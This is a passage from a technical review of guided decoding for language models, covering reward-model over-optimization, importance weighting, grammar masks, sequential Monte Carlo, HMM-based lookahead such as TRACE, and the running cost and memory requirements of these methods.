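so guidance amplifies the errors in the same way as it amplifies quality. Texts with large positive errors may be too rare to matter in the base model's output, but strong guidance can make them common. Imagine that 90% of texts have a score and a true quality of 0, and 9.99% have a score and a true quality of 2. The remaining 0.01% have a score of 10 but a true quality of $-1$.

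| Guidance | Average score | Average true quality | Share of overrated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01% |
| $\beta = 2$ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 1.3% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 6.12 | −0.19 | 57% |

Gentle guidance more than doubles the true quality. Stronger guidance raises the score by a further factor of ten, but most of the output is now text that the reward model overrates. This is *over-optimization*, and it can't be detected from the score alone. It happened in practice in Lin and Zhang's tests, where best-of-$N$ sampling eventually got worse.

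The KL penalty limits how far the output can move toward texts the reward model overrates, but it applies equally whether a high score reflects real quality or error. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites research on reinforcement learning in which an explicit KL penalty raised the reward model's score at a given KL divergence but did not raise the true reward. Choosing the guidance strength therefore requires a separate measure of quality. ARGS's average reward and Value-Filtered Decoding's safety scores don't provide one, because each came from the model that supplied the guide or its training labels.

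A threshold removes part of the problem. Value-Filtered Decoding treats all values above $c$ the same, so an extreme overestimate gains no more probability than a slight one. But if the network wrongly gives an unsafe text a value above $c$, the filter lets it through.

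## Errors of token-by-token reweighting and their correction

The program uses most of the guides described so far in the same way, whether they estimate a class probability or a value. It multiplies the base model's next-token probabilities by the guide's estimates, rescales the results to sum to 1 and draws a token. Whole texts follow the target distribution when the estimates are exact, but when they are approximate the rescaling distorts that distribution, sometimes even if every finished text has the attribute. The program can correct this distortion because it can calculate it while generating the text.

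### What rescaling discards

Suppose the guide gives each prefix a number $f$, its estimate of the probability that the finished text will have the attribute, and suppose it judges finished texts correctly. Before rescaling, the candidates' weights at one step add up to

$$L(x_{<t}) = \sum_v P(v \mid x_{<t})\,\frac{f(x_{<t}, v)}{f(x_{<t})},$$

and the program divides by $L$. If the estimates are exact, $L$ is always 1, which is the consistency condition that NADO tries to satisfy, so the division changes nothing. Otherwise $L$ varies from prefix to prefix, and the division discards that information. Multiplying the adjusted probabilities along a whole text gives

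$$q(x) \;\propto\; \frac{P(x)\,P(a \mid x)}{\prod_t L(x_{<t})}.$$

The numerator is proportional to the target distribution. The denominator differs between texts, so the program writes some too often and others too rarely.

In the two-branch example, the late check gives both openings $f = 1$ and scores only the finished text. At the second token, $L$ is the total probability of acceptable endings, which is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B. Dividing by $L$ guarantees an acceptable ending in both branches, so A and B texts come out equally often.

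Raising an exact predictor to a power causes the opposite error. In the earlier example, an exponent of 4 made B texts far too rare. It changes the factors for openings A and B from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.656 and 0.0001, but leaves those for finished texts at 1 or 0. At the second token, $L$ is therefore $0.9/0.656 = 1.37$ after A and $0.1/0.0001 = 1{,}000$ after B, and the program divides by $L$.

### Importance weights

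The remedy is to keep the values of $L$ and multiply them together. The product is the text's *importance weight*:

$$w(x) = \prod_t L(x_{<t}) \;\propto\; \frac{P(x)\,P(a \mid x)}{q(x)}.$$

With the late check, a text that starts with A gets a weight of 0.9 and one that starts with B gets 0.1. Half of the drafts start with each letter, so A's share of the total weight is $0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9$, as it should be. The weights require no extra model, because the program already calculates $L$ to rescale the probabilities.

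To return a single text, the program writes several drafts and picks one at random in proportion to their weights. With one draft, the weight has no effect, and the result starts with A half the time. This rises to 70% with two drafts, 85% with five and 88% with ten, and approaches 90% as the number of drafts grows.

The same weights would correct the exponent of 4 in principle, but B texts appear only about once in 6,600 drafts. A run of 1,000 drafts would usually contain none, and weighting can't restore a text that the program never wrote. Guidance that is too strong is therefore harder to correct than guidance that is too weak.

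### Grammar masks

Many applications need output that another program can read, such as JSON for a function call or SQL for a database query. Developers describe the format with a grammar, and a parser determines which tokens the grammar allows next. The decoder sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. This is called *masking*, or locally constrained decoding.

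A mask is a predictor that outputs only 0 or 1. If the test is exact, it outputs 1 when at least one valid text starts with the prefix, however improbable that text is. $L$ is then the total probability the base model gives to the allowed tokens.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates the distortion with strings of five binary digits. After an initial 0, only 0s are allowed, while any digits may follow an initial 1, so the valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the base model assigns all strings equal probability, each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. But the mask leaves the first digit free, so half of the sampled strings start with 0 and are then forced to be 00000, giving that string a probability of 1/2. Importance weights would correct this. The mask forces the last four digits of 00000, each of which had a probability of 1/2 under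 the base model, so the string's weight is 1/16. All other valid strings have a weight of 1. Multiplying each string's masked probability by its weight gives 1/32 for all 17.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the effect of a mask by the KL divergence from the base model. Each step adds $-\log L$ on average, where $L$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens under the base model, so the divergence becomes large when those tokens are repeatedly improbable. In the paper's toy example, $L$ was always below 0.53 and was close to zero for the first few tokens.

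However, any method that enforces the rule must diverge somewhat from the base model. In the five-digit example, masking has a divergence of 1.39 and exact conditioning has a divergence of 0.63, so only the difference, about 0.75, is error.

Masks can also lead to dead ends in ordinary language. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the prompt "The Fed says" and a rule against words of more than five letters. With a mask, the model started to write about "a 30-yr fixed mortg". The mask allowed "mortg" because it has only five letters, but the model then had no natural way to continue. A mask blocks tokens that break the rule immediately, but it doesn't account for how hard it will be to continue after the tokens it allows.

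### Learning from dead ends

Park and colleagues studied this distortion in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) and proposed a method, ASAp, to remove it. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, they define the *expected future grammaticality* of a prefix as the probability that the base model would finish it as a valid text. This probability is the exact factor from Bayes' rule when the attribute is grammatical correctness.

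ASAp starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them as it finds invalid beginnings. In the five-digit example, the initial estimate for strings that start with 0 is 1. Finding that 01 is invalid rules out half of those strings and lowers the estimate to 1/2. Finding 001, 0001 and 00001 lowers it to 1/16, the exact value. From then on, the program draws 0 as the first digit with the correct probability of 1/17.

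As *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains, this works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. But ASAp has to find each error before it can subtract its probability, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* reports that in Park and colleagues' own tests, the method could need thousands of samples before it began to converge. The corrections also apply to only one prompt, because a different prompt changes all the probabilities.

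### Sequential Monte Carlo

Importance weights avoid this search, but the program has to finish every draft before it chooses among them. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) uses the weights earlier, to drop weak drafts and copy promising ones. The program starts with $N$ empty drafts, called *particles*, each with a weight of 1. It then repeats three operations:

1. **Extend.** It adds a token to every unfinished draft, drawn from a *proposal distribution* such as the masked base model.
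2. **Weight.** It multiplies each draft's weight by $L$ for that step, and by the change in any other score that the proposal didn't include.
3. **Resample.** It draws $N$ drafts from the current set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and then gives them all the same weight.

The procedure stops when every draft is finished. In the five-digit example, a draft that starts with 0 loses half its weight with each further digit, so resampling can remove it before it is complete.

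Resampling adds randomness of its own, so programs usually do it only when the weights have become very uneven. In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) measure this with the *effective sample size*,

$$\hat N = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

and resample when it falls below a threshold such as $N/3$. Ten equal weights give 10. Five weights of 0.9 and five of 0.1 give 6.1, and the value approaches 1 when a single draft has nearly all the weight.

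SMC's output approaches the target distribution as $N$ grows, but a small $N$ causes several problems. If no draft contains a good opening, resampling can't create one. Repeated copying can also leave all the drafts with the same opening, so ten outputs may vary much less than ten independent samples. And a draft can disappear because of one improbable token, even if likely tokens would have followed it. Loula and colleagues note that the number of drafts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the proposal.

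In the two-branch example, with the late check as the proposal, the weights stay equal until the last token, so SMC does no better than writing all the drafts and then choosing among them. SMC saves work only when the guide detects a problem before the text is finished.

Lew and colleagues reduce copying by changing the resampling step. Their program extends each of $N$ drafts in $K$ ways, keeps every candidate whose weight is above a cutoff, and fills the remaining places by drawing from the other candidates at random without replacement. A cache stores the model's calculations for openings that several drafts share. Under the rule against long words, the program wrote a fluent continuation that began "it will buy \$100B in debt per month".

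They also explain why *beam search*, which looks for the most probable text, doesn't solve the same problem. With a wide search, the best continuation they found for "The Fed says" was "no". LLaMA 7B gives this continuation a log-probability of −11.74, which is a probability of about eight in a million. Longer continuations are much more likely as a group, but their probability is divided among so many texts that each one is less likely than "no". A wider search therefore favours short texts, while SMC with more drafts gets closer to the target distribution.

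### Tests on code, queries and molecules

Loula and colleagues divide the requirements of a task into two groups. Cheap tests, such as a grammar, form the mask. Expensive tests run on the drafts and change their weights. Four tasks show how this works:

- In goal inference, a model translates a description of an agent's goal into a planning language. The expensive test simulates a known plan and checks whether the result matches the goal that the model has written.
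- In data science, the model writes Python code. The test runs the completed lines and looks for errors.
- For database queries, the test checks that each column belongs to the table named in the query.
- For molecules written as strings of symbols, a chemical validator tests each draft.

The base model was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters in every task except data science, which used Llama 3 70B. The scores below are shares of correct answers, except for the molecule score, which rates from 0 to 1 how closely a molecule resembles a drug. Methods with weights used ten drafts. Data science has no scores in the middle two rows because the model already wrote grammatical Python without a mask.

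| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
| Grammar mask | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Mask with importance weights | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| SMC with all tests | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Correcting the mask's distortion raised the scores for molecules and queries by only about 0.04 and made no significant difference to goal inference. Loula and colleagues suggest that masks may distort these formal languages less than ordinary prose. The compute-intensive tests, which add information that the base model doesn't have, brought large improvements in goal inference, molecules and data science, but only a small one in database queries. In data science, the test runs the code on the same test case later used to grade the answer, although it checks only for errors and not for the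 right result.

Resampling improved results on every task except database queries. In three of the four tasks, SMC with a tenth as many drafts did at least as well as importance weighting alone. For one typical problem in each task, the team estimated how far each method's output was from the target distribution. Leaving out the weights moved the output significantly further away in all four problems, so the weights corrected the distribution even where the scores hardly changed.

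### Sampling without checking every token

Masking requires testing every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000. Fast methods exist for grammars, but not for arbitrary tests such as running a program. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) avoid testing most tokens by using rejection sampling to choose each token.

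The program draws a token from the base model and tests it. If the token fails, the program removes it from the vocabulary and draws again. The first token to pass has exactly the same distribution as one drawn with a full mask. But the program hasn't tested the remaining tokens, so it can't compute $L$, which is needed for the importance weight.

To estimate $L$, the program keeps drawing, with the failed tokens still removed, until a second token passes. It uses this second token only for the estimate

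$$\hat L = \frac{1 - \psi}{n + 1},$$

where $\psi$ is the total base-model probability of the tokens that failed before the first success, and $n$ is the number that failed in both rounds.

Consider branch B of the earlier example, with one acceptable ending of probability 0.1 and one unacceptable ending of probability 0.9. There are three possible outcomes:

| Result of the draws | Probability | Estimate of $L$ |
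|---|---|---|
| Acceptable ending in both rounds, no failures | 0.01 | 1 |
| Failure in the second round only | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Failure in the first round | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The average estimate is $0.01 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.1$, which is the true value of $L$. Single estimates can be far off, but SMC still converges to the target distribution if the weights are correct on average. The errors do add noise, so the program may need more drafts.

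Lipkin and colleagues compared this method with four others on five tasks, using 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Three tasks resemble those of Loula and colleagues. In the other two, the output has to follow a JSON specification or a complex text pattern. The second row of the table gives a single draft with the same distribution as masking. "Filter whole texts" writes ten texts and discards the invalid ones. "SMC, test after drawing" also uses ten drafts, but it draws tokens from the unmasked base model and then drops drafts that fail. The last row uses five drafts.

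| Method | Queries | JSON | Goal inference | Molecules | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.032 | 0.150 | 0.570 |
| Token rejection, one draft | 0.569 | 0.781 | 0.180 | 0.568 | 0.993 |
| Filter whole texts | 0.600 | 0.845 | 0.205 | 0.539 | 0.781 |
| SMC, test after drawing | 0.596 | 0.866 | 0.479 | 0.549 | 0.796 |
| SMC with token rejection | 0.608 | 0.903 | 0.528 | 0.568 | 0.990 |

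For molecules and patterns, the test is exact, so it rejects a prefix as soon as no valid text can follow. SMC did no better than a single draft on these tasks. In the other tasks, the test can accept a prefix that has no valid ending, and SMC helped by dropping drafts that reached such a dead end. The largest improvement was in goal inference, from 0.180 to 0.528.

These scores provide little evidence about the distribution over valid texts. Any string that follows the pattern counts as a success, so a program that wrote the same valid string every time would get a perfect score.

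Full masking was practical as a comparison only on the pattern task, where it took 6.91 seconds per text. A single draft with token rejection took 0.13 seconds and had similar accuracy. The new method usually tested only two or three tokens per step. It gets faster as the base model improves, because a better model proposes fewer invalid tokens.

### Twisted SMC: predicting the weights in advance

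Grammar tests can reveal problems as the text grows, but the attribute classifiers used for toxicity judge finished texts. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, by Zhao and colleagues, adds a learned estimate of the final score, called a *twist function* and written $\psi$. It has the same purpose as FUDGE's predictor or a value function. At each step, SMC multiplies a draft's weight by

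$$\frac{P(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\cdot\frac{\psi(x_1 \dots x_t)}{\psi(x_{<t})},$$

where $q$ is the proposal distribution. At the last token, the true score of the finished text replaces $\psi$. Over the whole text, the intermediate values of $\psi$ cancel, so a poor twist function makes SMC less efficient but doesn't change the distribution to which it converges.

In the two-branch example with exact twist values, after the first token a draft that starts with A has nine times the weight of one that starts with B. Resampling therefore favours A before the program has written any endings. The program can also use $\psi$ in the proposal, which is the same as guided decoding with FUDGE's formula. SMC then corrects the remaining errors.

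Zhao and colleagues train the twist function by *contrastive twist learning*, which raises $\psi$ for the openings of texts from the target distribution and lowers it for openings that the current twist function makes too common. If rejection sampling is too slow to supply texts from the target distribution, SMC with the partly trained twist function provides approximate samples.

**Rare unwanted text.** Developers sometimes want to sample harmful text to find out what a model might write. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, looking for stories that began "Once upon a time, there was a" and that a classifier scored as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Importance weighting of ordinary samples generally found none, even with the largest number tested.

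SMC found such stories when it drew tokens from the base model and resampled with the learned twist function, but it needed many drafts. Using the twist function in the proposal reduced the number of drafts by orders of magnitude. Resampling then made no noticeable difference, because the proposal was already close to the target distribution. The test shows that a good learned guide can reach very rare text, but the test used only a tiny model and one short opening.

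**Bounds on the sampling error.** Zhao and colleagues also show how to measure how far SMC's output is from the target distribution. The average importance weight is an unbiased estimate of the probability $P(a)$, but its logarithm is too low on average unless sampling is perfect. Averaging this logarithm over runs therefore gives a lower bound on $\log P(a)$. For an upper bound, the program places one exact sample from the target distribution among the drafts, keeps it through every resampling step and averages the logarithm again. The gap between the two bounds is an upper limit on the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between SMC's output and the target distribution.

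For the late check with a single draft, the weight is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, so the lower bound is $\frac{1}{2}(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.1) = -1.20$. Under the target distribution, the weight is 0.9 nine times in ten, so the upper bound is $0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 = -0.33$. The true value is $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$. The bounds get closer as the number of drafts grows, so the gap between them shows whether there are enough drafts. But the upper bound requires at least one exact sample, which may be hard to get for a rare attribute.

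The same bounds can measure the error of a guide used without SMC. In the table below, $q$ is the method's distribution and $p$ is the target distribution. The first number, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, is high when a method produces texts that are rare under the target. The second, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is high when a method misses texts that the target contains. The toxic target here is softer than before because it weights each story in proportion to its toxicity score. The review task used GPT-2 Medium. In the infilling task, the model had to write 15 tokens that led to a given ten-token ending.

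| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| DPG, a training-time method | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |
| PPO, a training-time method | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |

FUDGE's training was clearly less accurate than contrastive learning in all three tasks, even though both aim at the same distribution. For toxic stories, this may be because few training texts have the attribute, which was also a problem for NADO. All the guides did badly at infilling, where each ending creates a different target distribution.

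### Exact lookahead in a simpler model

SMC corrects poor estimates after the fact. Another approach is to estimate the future with a simpler model than the base model. Exact calculation is possible with a *hidden Markov model* (HMM), an older kind of language model that is always in one of a limited number of hidden states. The current state determines the probabilities of the current token and the next state, so once the state is known, the prefix gives no further information about the HMM's future tokens.

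Distillation adapts the HMM to the base model by training the HMM to give high probability to a large number of texts written by the base model. The base model still writes the output, while the HMM estimates how likely each candidate token is to lead to success.

*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023) introduced this method as GeLaTo and used it to make the output contain given words. Its successor, Ctrl-G, from *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024), accepts any rule that can be checked by a *finite automaton*, a simple program with a fixed number of states. The states could record, for example, which of three required words have appeared. Ctrl-G works backward from the end of the text to compute, for each pair of HMM state and automaton state, the probability that the finished text will satisfy the rule.

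The automaton represents the rule exactly, so a token that would make success impossible gets a probability of zero. GeLaTo therefore satisfied its constraints 100% of the time. But the probabilities of the remaining tokens depend on the HMM's predictions, which only approximate the base model's. Ctrl-G used a 2-billion-parameter HMM to guide a 7-billion-parameter model, which then beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting text under logical rules. Those were leading models when Ctrl-G appeared in 2024, but the result is weak evidence of how it compares with current ones.

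### TRACE: lookahead for toxicity

In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) extend the method to attributes without a strict rule. The calculation remains exact only if the classifier has a very simple form. TRACE gives every token $v$ a weight $w(v)$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i).$$

Let $S_t(z)$ be the expected product of the weights after position $t$ if the HMM is in state $z$. At the end of the text $S_n(z) = 1$, and the earlier values follow from

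$$S_t(z) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z)\; S_{t+1}(z') \sum_v P(v \mid z')\,w(v).$$

The program calculates these values once and reuses them for every text. While writing, it tracks the probability of each hidden state given the prefix. It then multiplies the weights of the tokens so far by the average of $S_t(z)$ over the states, which gives the factor for Bayes' rule.

A product of token weights can't represent that "kill" is harmless in "kill time". Weng and colleagues confirmed that neural classifiers judged toxicity better than TRACE's classifier, so TRACE combines a weaker classifier with better lookahead. Training also penalizes the classifier most for overrating texts that are almost certainly toxic.

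On GPT-2 Large, TRACE lowered toxicity probability from 0.254 to 0.026 and raised perplexity from 25.6 to 27.5. The published comparison with GeDi and DExperts uses their 2021 scores, which come from an older version of Perspective. By Deng and Raffel's rescored figures, TRACE removes about as much toxicity as DExperts, with somewhat lower perplexity.

TRACE also worked on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, where it lowered toxicity probability from 0.23 to 0.02. With an HMM trained on one million samples instead of ten million, the probability was 0.03. Weng and colleagues conclude that a better HMM, trained on more data, improves control.

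A new attribute needs only new token weights, which take seconds to train. Weng and colleagues trained weights for 76 fictional and historical characters, using about 300 questions and answers for each. An automatic classifier rated most of the guided outputs as closer to the character than the prompted ones. But when asked to define freedom as Thor, the guided model wrote about Loki and Odin in the third person, while the prompted model answered the question. Token weights seem to capture a character's vocabulary better than its point of view.

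### Guarantees for the constraint and the distribution

For a strict rule, a method can guarantee that every text it returns is valid, that the texts follow the target distribution, or both. These are the guarantees when the test for finished texts is correct:

| Method | Every returned text is valid | Texts follow the target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | Yes | Yes, but with no limit on the time |
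| Mask with an exact test | Yes, if the text ends before the length limit | No |
| ASAp | Yes | Only in the limit of many samples |
| SMC, including twisted SMC | Yes, if at least one draft survives | Only in the limit of many drafts |
| GeLaTo and Ctrl-G | Yes | No, unless the HMM matches the base model |
| GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts and TRACE | No | No |

The conditions in the second column matter in practice. In Lipkin and colleagues' tests, even the full mask produced a matching string only 97.8% of the time, probably because some strings reached the length limit. SMC with token rejection failed on almost 10% of the JSON tasks, presumably because none of its five drafts was valid.

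SMC's guarantee about the output distribution also requires the program to choose its final draft at random, with probability proportional to each draft's weight. Always taking the draft with the highest weight may produce more correct answers, but the output then no longer follows the target distribution, however many drafts there are.

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies SMC to small models with strict yes-or-no constraints. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve a model's output under a grammar, and its tests include SMC with Lipkin and colleagues' token sampler as a baseline.

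Dang and colleagues combine SMC with an HMM, which guides the proposal toward openings that are likely to lead to valid texts. The importance weights correct the HMM's errors. They use rejection sampling as a reference. Their results on function calls suggest that the method works even with a fairly inaccurate HMM. The theory predicts this, since the HMM affects how many drafts SMC needs but not the distribution it converges to.

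## Running cost and access requirements

SMC runs the base model separately for each draft, so ten drafts take about ten times the computation of one. PPLM can take even more, because it runs the base model forward and backward several times per token. Most other guided decoding methods add less computation, and a fine-tuned model needs no more than the original.

### Model passes per token

A *pass* is one run of a network to process a new token. The network stores its keys and values for earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process those again. Unguided writing takes one pass of the base model per token, and guidance adds the following:

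| Method | Extra work per token |
|---|---|
| Classifier run on every candidate | About 50,000 classifier passes with GPT-2's vocabulary |
| FUDGE | 200 passes of a small predictor |
| ARGS and RAD | 10 to 50 passes of a reward model |
| GeDi | Two passes of a small language model |
| DExperts | One pass each of two language models, usually small |
| Self-debiasing (one attribute), classifier-free guidance | One more pass of the base model |
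| PPLM, for toxicity | Ten forward and ten backward passes of the base model |
| SMC with $N$ drafts | $N - 1$ more passes of the base model, plus any tests |
| TRACE | No network passes, only arithmetic on the HMM |

PPLM's cost also rises as the text grows, because it updates the stored keys and values of the whole prefix.

These counts give a pass of a small model the same weight as a pass of a large one. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) counts arithmetic operations instead. If a reward model scores ten candidates, the computation per token is $C_{\text{base}} + 10\,C_{\text{reward}}$. With the same reward model, guidance added 4.3 times the base model's computation for GPT-2 Large, but 0.47 times for Llama 2 7B. A guide of fixed size therefore adds relatively less computation as the base model grows. Best-of-$N$ sampling, which writes $N$ full answers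 and chooses one, adds nine times the base model's computation when $N$ is ten, whatever the model's size.

### Measured times on GPT-2

Krause and colleagues timed the generation of 256-token texts on a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. According to *GeDi*, GPT-2 XL took 0.060 seconds per token by itself, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. GeDi added 58% to the time per token, while PPLM made generation 52 times slower. The small recurrent classifier they tried in place of the guide was slightly slower than GeDi and used more memory, because it had to process every token in the vocabulary.

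Liu and colleagues timed the methods in their DExperts experiments on a Quadro 6000 workstation GPU, with GPT-2 Large as the base model and continuations of up to 20 tokens.

| Method | Seconds per continuation | Relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.094 | 1.0 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| DExperts, medium guides | 0.240 | 2.6 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.248 | 2.6 |
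| GeDi | 0.276 | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.334 | 3.6 |
| PPLM | 25.39 | 270 |

The two small guides together have a third as many parameters as the base model, but they doubled the generation time. Small networks spend much of their time on fixed overheads, such as starting each operation on the GPU, so estimates of their running time based on parameter counts are too low.

PPLM's slowdown is five times as large in the DExperts test as on the V100, probably because the faster methods ran in batches, processing several texts together, and PPLM didn't. In the DExperts test, GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds for 20 tokens, or about 5 milliseconds per token. GPT-2 XL is only twice as large but took 60 milliseconds per token on the V100.

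FUDGE took at most 15 minutes to write the 420 texts of the topic task on a Quadro RTX 6000, while Yang and Klein report "a few hours" for PPLM. Each text had 80 tokens, so FUDGE took no more than 0.027 seconds per token, including the time to run the base model. If "a few" means three, PPLM took about 0.3 seconds per token. At that rate, PPLM was much faster than in the GeDi test, partly because it uses three updates per token for topics and ten for toxicity.

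### Why parallel passes cost less than their number suggests

When a GPU generates a single text, it spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory. Each time it loads them, it can add a token to several texts. *SimpleTool* (2026) measured the slowdown from doing this on six Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Generating eight sequences at once made each step only 8.2% slower, on average, than generating one.

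GeDi's two passes use the same weights, so they can run as a batch of two, whereas DExperts requires the GPU to load two guides with different weights. Like GeDi's passes, SMC's drafts share one model, and generating ten may take hardly longer than generating one when the GPU serves a single user. On a busy server, however, the extra drafts take up batch slots that other users' requests could have filled, so each GPU serves fewer users.

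Batching also helps explain the timings in the preprint *GenARM* (2024), which used a 7-billion-parameter base model, a guide of the same size and one RTX A6000. GenARM took 7.28 seconds to write 128 tokens, and ARGS took only 7.74 seconds despite its extra reward-model passes. Methods that generate extra text were much slower. CARDS, which repeatedly writes and scores short segments, took 87 seconds, and Transfer-Q, which extends each of ten candidates by 20 tokens before scoring it, took 131 seconds.

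### Timings on newer models and hardware

One extra pass of the base model still nearly doubles decoding time with newer models. *CoCoLex* (2025) timed two methods that compare a model's logits with and without a source document, much as classifier-free guidance compares them with and without the prompt. On an A100 GPU, the two methods took 1.71 to 1.77 times as long per token as ordinary decoding.

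Some safety methods are slower. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) combines the logits of models with different vocabularies. At its default setting, it took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as the base model on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a recent workstation GPU. A faster setting took about twice as long as the base model and kept roughly 80% of the safety benefit. Proxy-tuning fell in the same range as the default setting. So did checking prompts and answers with Llama Guard, which means a separate safety filter is not necessarily faster than guidance.

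Tokens per second can be a misleading measure of speed if guidance changes the length of the answers. *TARo* (2026) adds a small network to GenARM that sets the guidance strength for each token. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs and Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the version that reads the logits of the whole vocabulary generated 32.5 tokens per second, compared with GenARM's 80.7. But it completed slightly more maths problems per second (0.0161 against 0.0141) because its answers were about 65% shorter. These tests used unoptimized code and didn't include the base model's speed without guidance, so they can't show how much guidance slows generation.

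The methods that need the least computation avoid a second network. Weng and colleagues found that generating a single text took about 1.1 times as long with TRACE, and about 3 times as long with a prompt containing worked examples, because the base model had to process a longer text. *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens* (2024) inserts extra parameters into the base model so that one pass gives both the next-token probabilities and a reward. This method took 1.03 times as long as unguided decoding, compared with 2.07 times for ARGS with a separate reward model. With top-k sampling, its average reward was almost as high as that of ARGS (4.69 against 4.79).

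### When training becomes cheaper

A training-time method has a fixed cost, while the cost of guidance grows with every token. If fine-tuning the base model takes $T$ seconds of GPU time and guidance adds $\delta$ seconds per token, the two have used equal GPU time after

$$N = \frac{T}{\delta}$$

tokens. GeDi added 0.035 seconds per token on the V100. If fine-tuning takes 24 GPU-hours, or 86,400 seconds, guidance has used up the same amount after about 2.5 million tokens. That is fewer than 10,000 texts of 256 tokens. A full run of RealToxicityPrompts produces up to 50 million tokens, for which guidance at this rate would take an extra 486 GPU-hours.

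This calculation leaves out the cost of training the guide. Liu and colleagues' expert and anti-expert took about 3 hours to train at the small size, 8 at the medium size and 16 at the large size. Weng and colleagues list 16 hours for further pretraining of the base model and 5 for GeDi's guide, although the figures come from different GPUs. With guide training included, the formula becomes

$$N = \frac{T - T_{\text{guide}}}{\delta},$$

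so a saving of 11 hours lasts for only 1.1 million tokens. Guides as large as the base model take about as long to train as the base model does, so they save nothing.

Batching changes the result in favour of guidance. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B on one H100 produced 24 tokens per second when handling one request at a time, 654 in batches of 32, and 13,393 with vLLM, a program that manages batches automatically. If batches of 32 reduced GeDi's extra time by the same factor of 27, the break-even point would move from 2.5 million tokens to 67 million. Training wouldn't speed up in the same way, because it already processes texts in batches. To gain the further factor of 20 from vLLM, developers would have to make the guide run efficiently inside it, and research code often runs outside such systems.

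Developers also have to repeat fine-tuning whenever they replace the base model, but they can keep a guide from GeDi, FUDGE or DExperts if the new model uses the same tokens. With four successive base models, 24 hours of fine-tuning for each and one guide that took 5 hours to train, the break-even point rises to 9.4 million tokens at the V100's speed. Guides that depend on one base model do not save this training time. SASA's boundary, for example, lies in the hidden states of a particular model, and a value function trained on one model's answers may be wrong for another's.

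TRACE's HMM also depends on the base model. For GPT-2 Large, generating the training texts took about 18 hours and training the HMM took 2 hours. After that, each new attribute took at most ten seconds. Each GeDi guide takes 5 hours, so TRACE's total preparation time is shorter than GeDi's for five or more attributes.

### Memory for the guide

A model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB for its weights at two bytes per parameter, a common format. A guide of the same size doubles this, which matches the 2.02-fold memory use that *Predicting Rewards Alongside Tokens* measured for ARGS. Proxy-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model with two 7-billion-parameter models adds 28 GB to 140 GB, or 20%. GeDi needs one copy of its guide's weights for both control codes, while DExperts needs two models. Each pass also needs its own stored keys and values, so memory grows with the number of drafts in SMC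 and with the length of the text.

### Tokens and interfaces

GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts need a guide that uses the same tokens as the base model. If the base model writes "unhappy" as "un" and "happy" but the guide treats it as one token, the guide has no score that corresponds to the base model's "un". Byte-level sampling and ALIGNBEAM avoid this requirement, though doing so slows ALIGNBEAM down, as described above. A reward model that takes text as input can also convert each candidate into its own tokens, but an unfinished word may then be unlike anything in its training data.

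The methods also need different kinds of access to the base model:

| Access needed while writing | Methods |
|---|---|
| Finished texts | Rejection sampling, best-of-$N$ |
| Next-token probabilities | GeDi, FUDGE, DExperts, ARGS, RAD, TRACE, SMC |
| Hidden states | SASA, Value-Filtered Decoding |
| Hidden states and gradients | PPLM |

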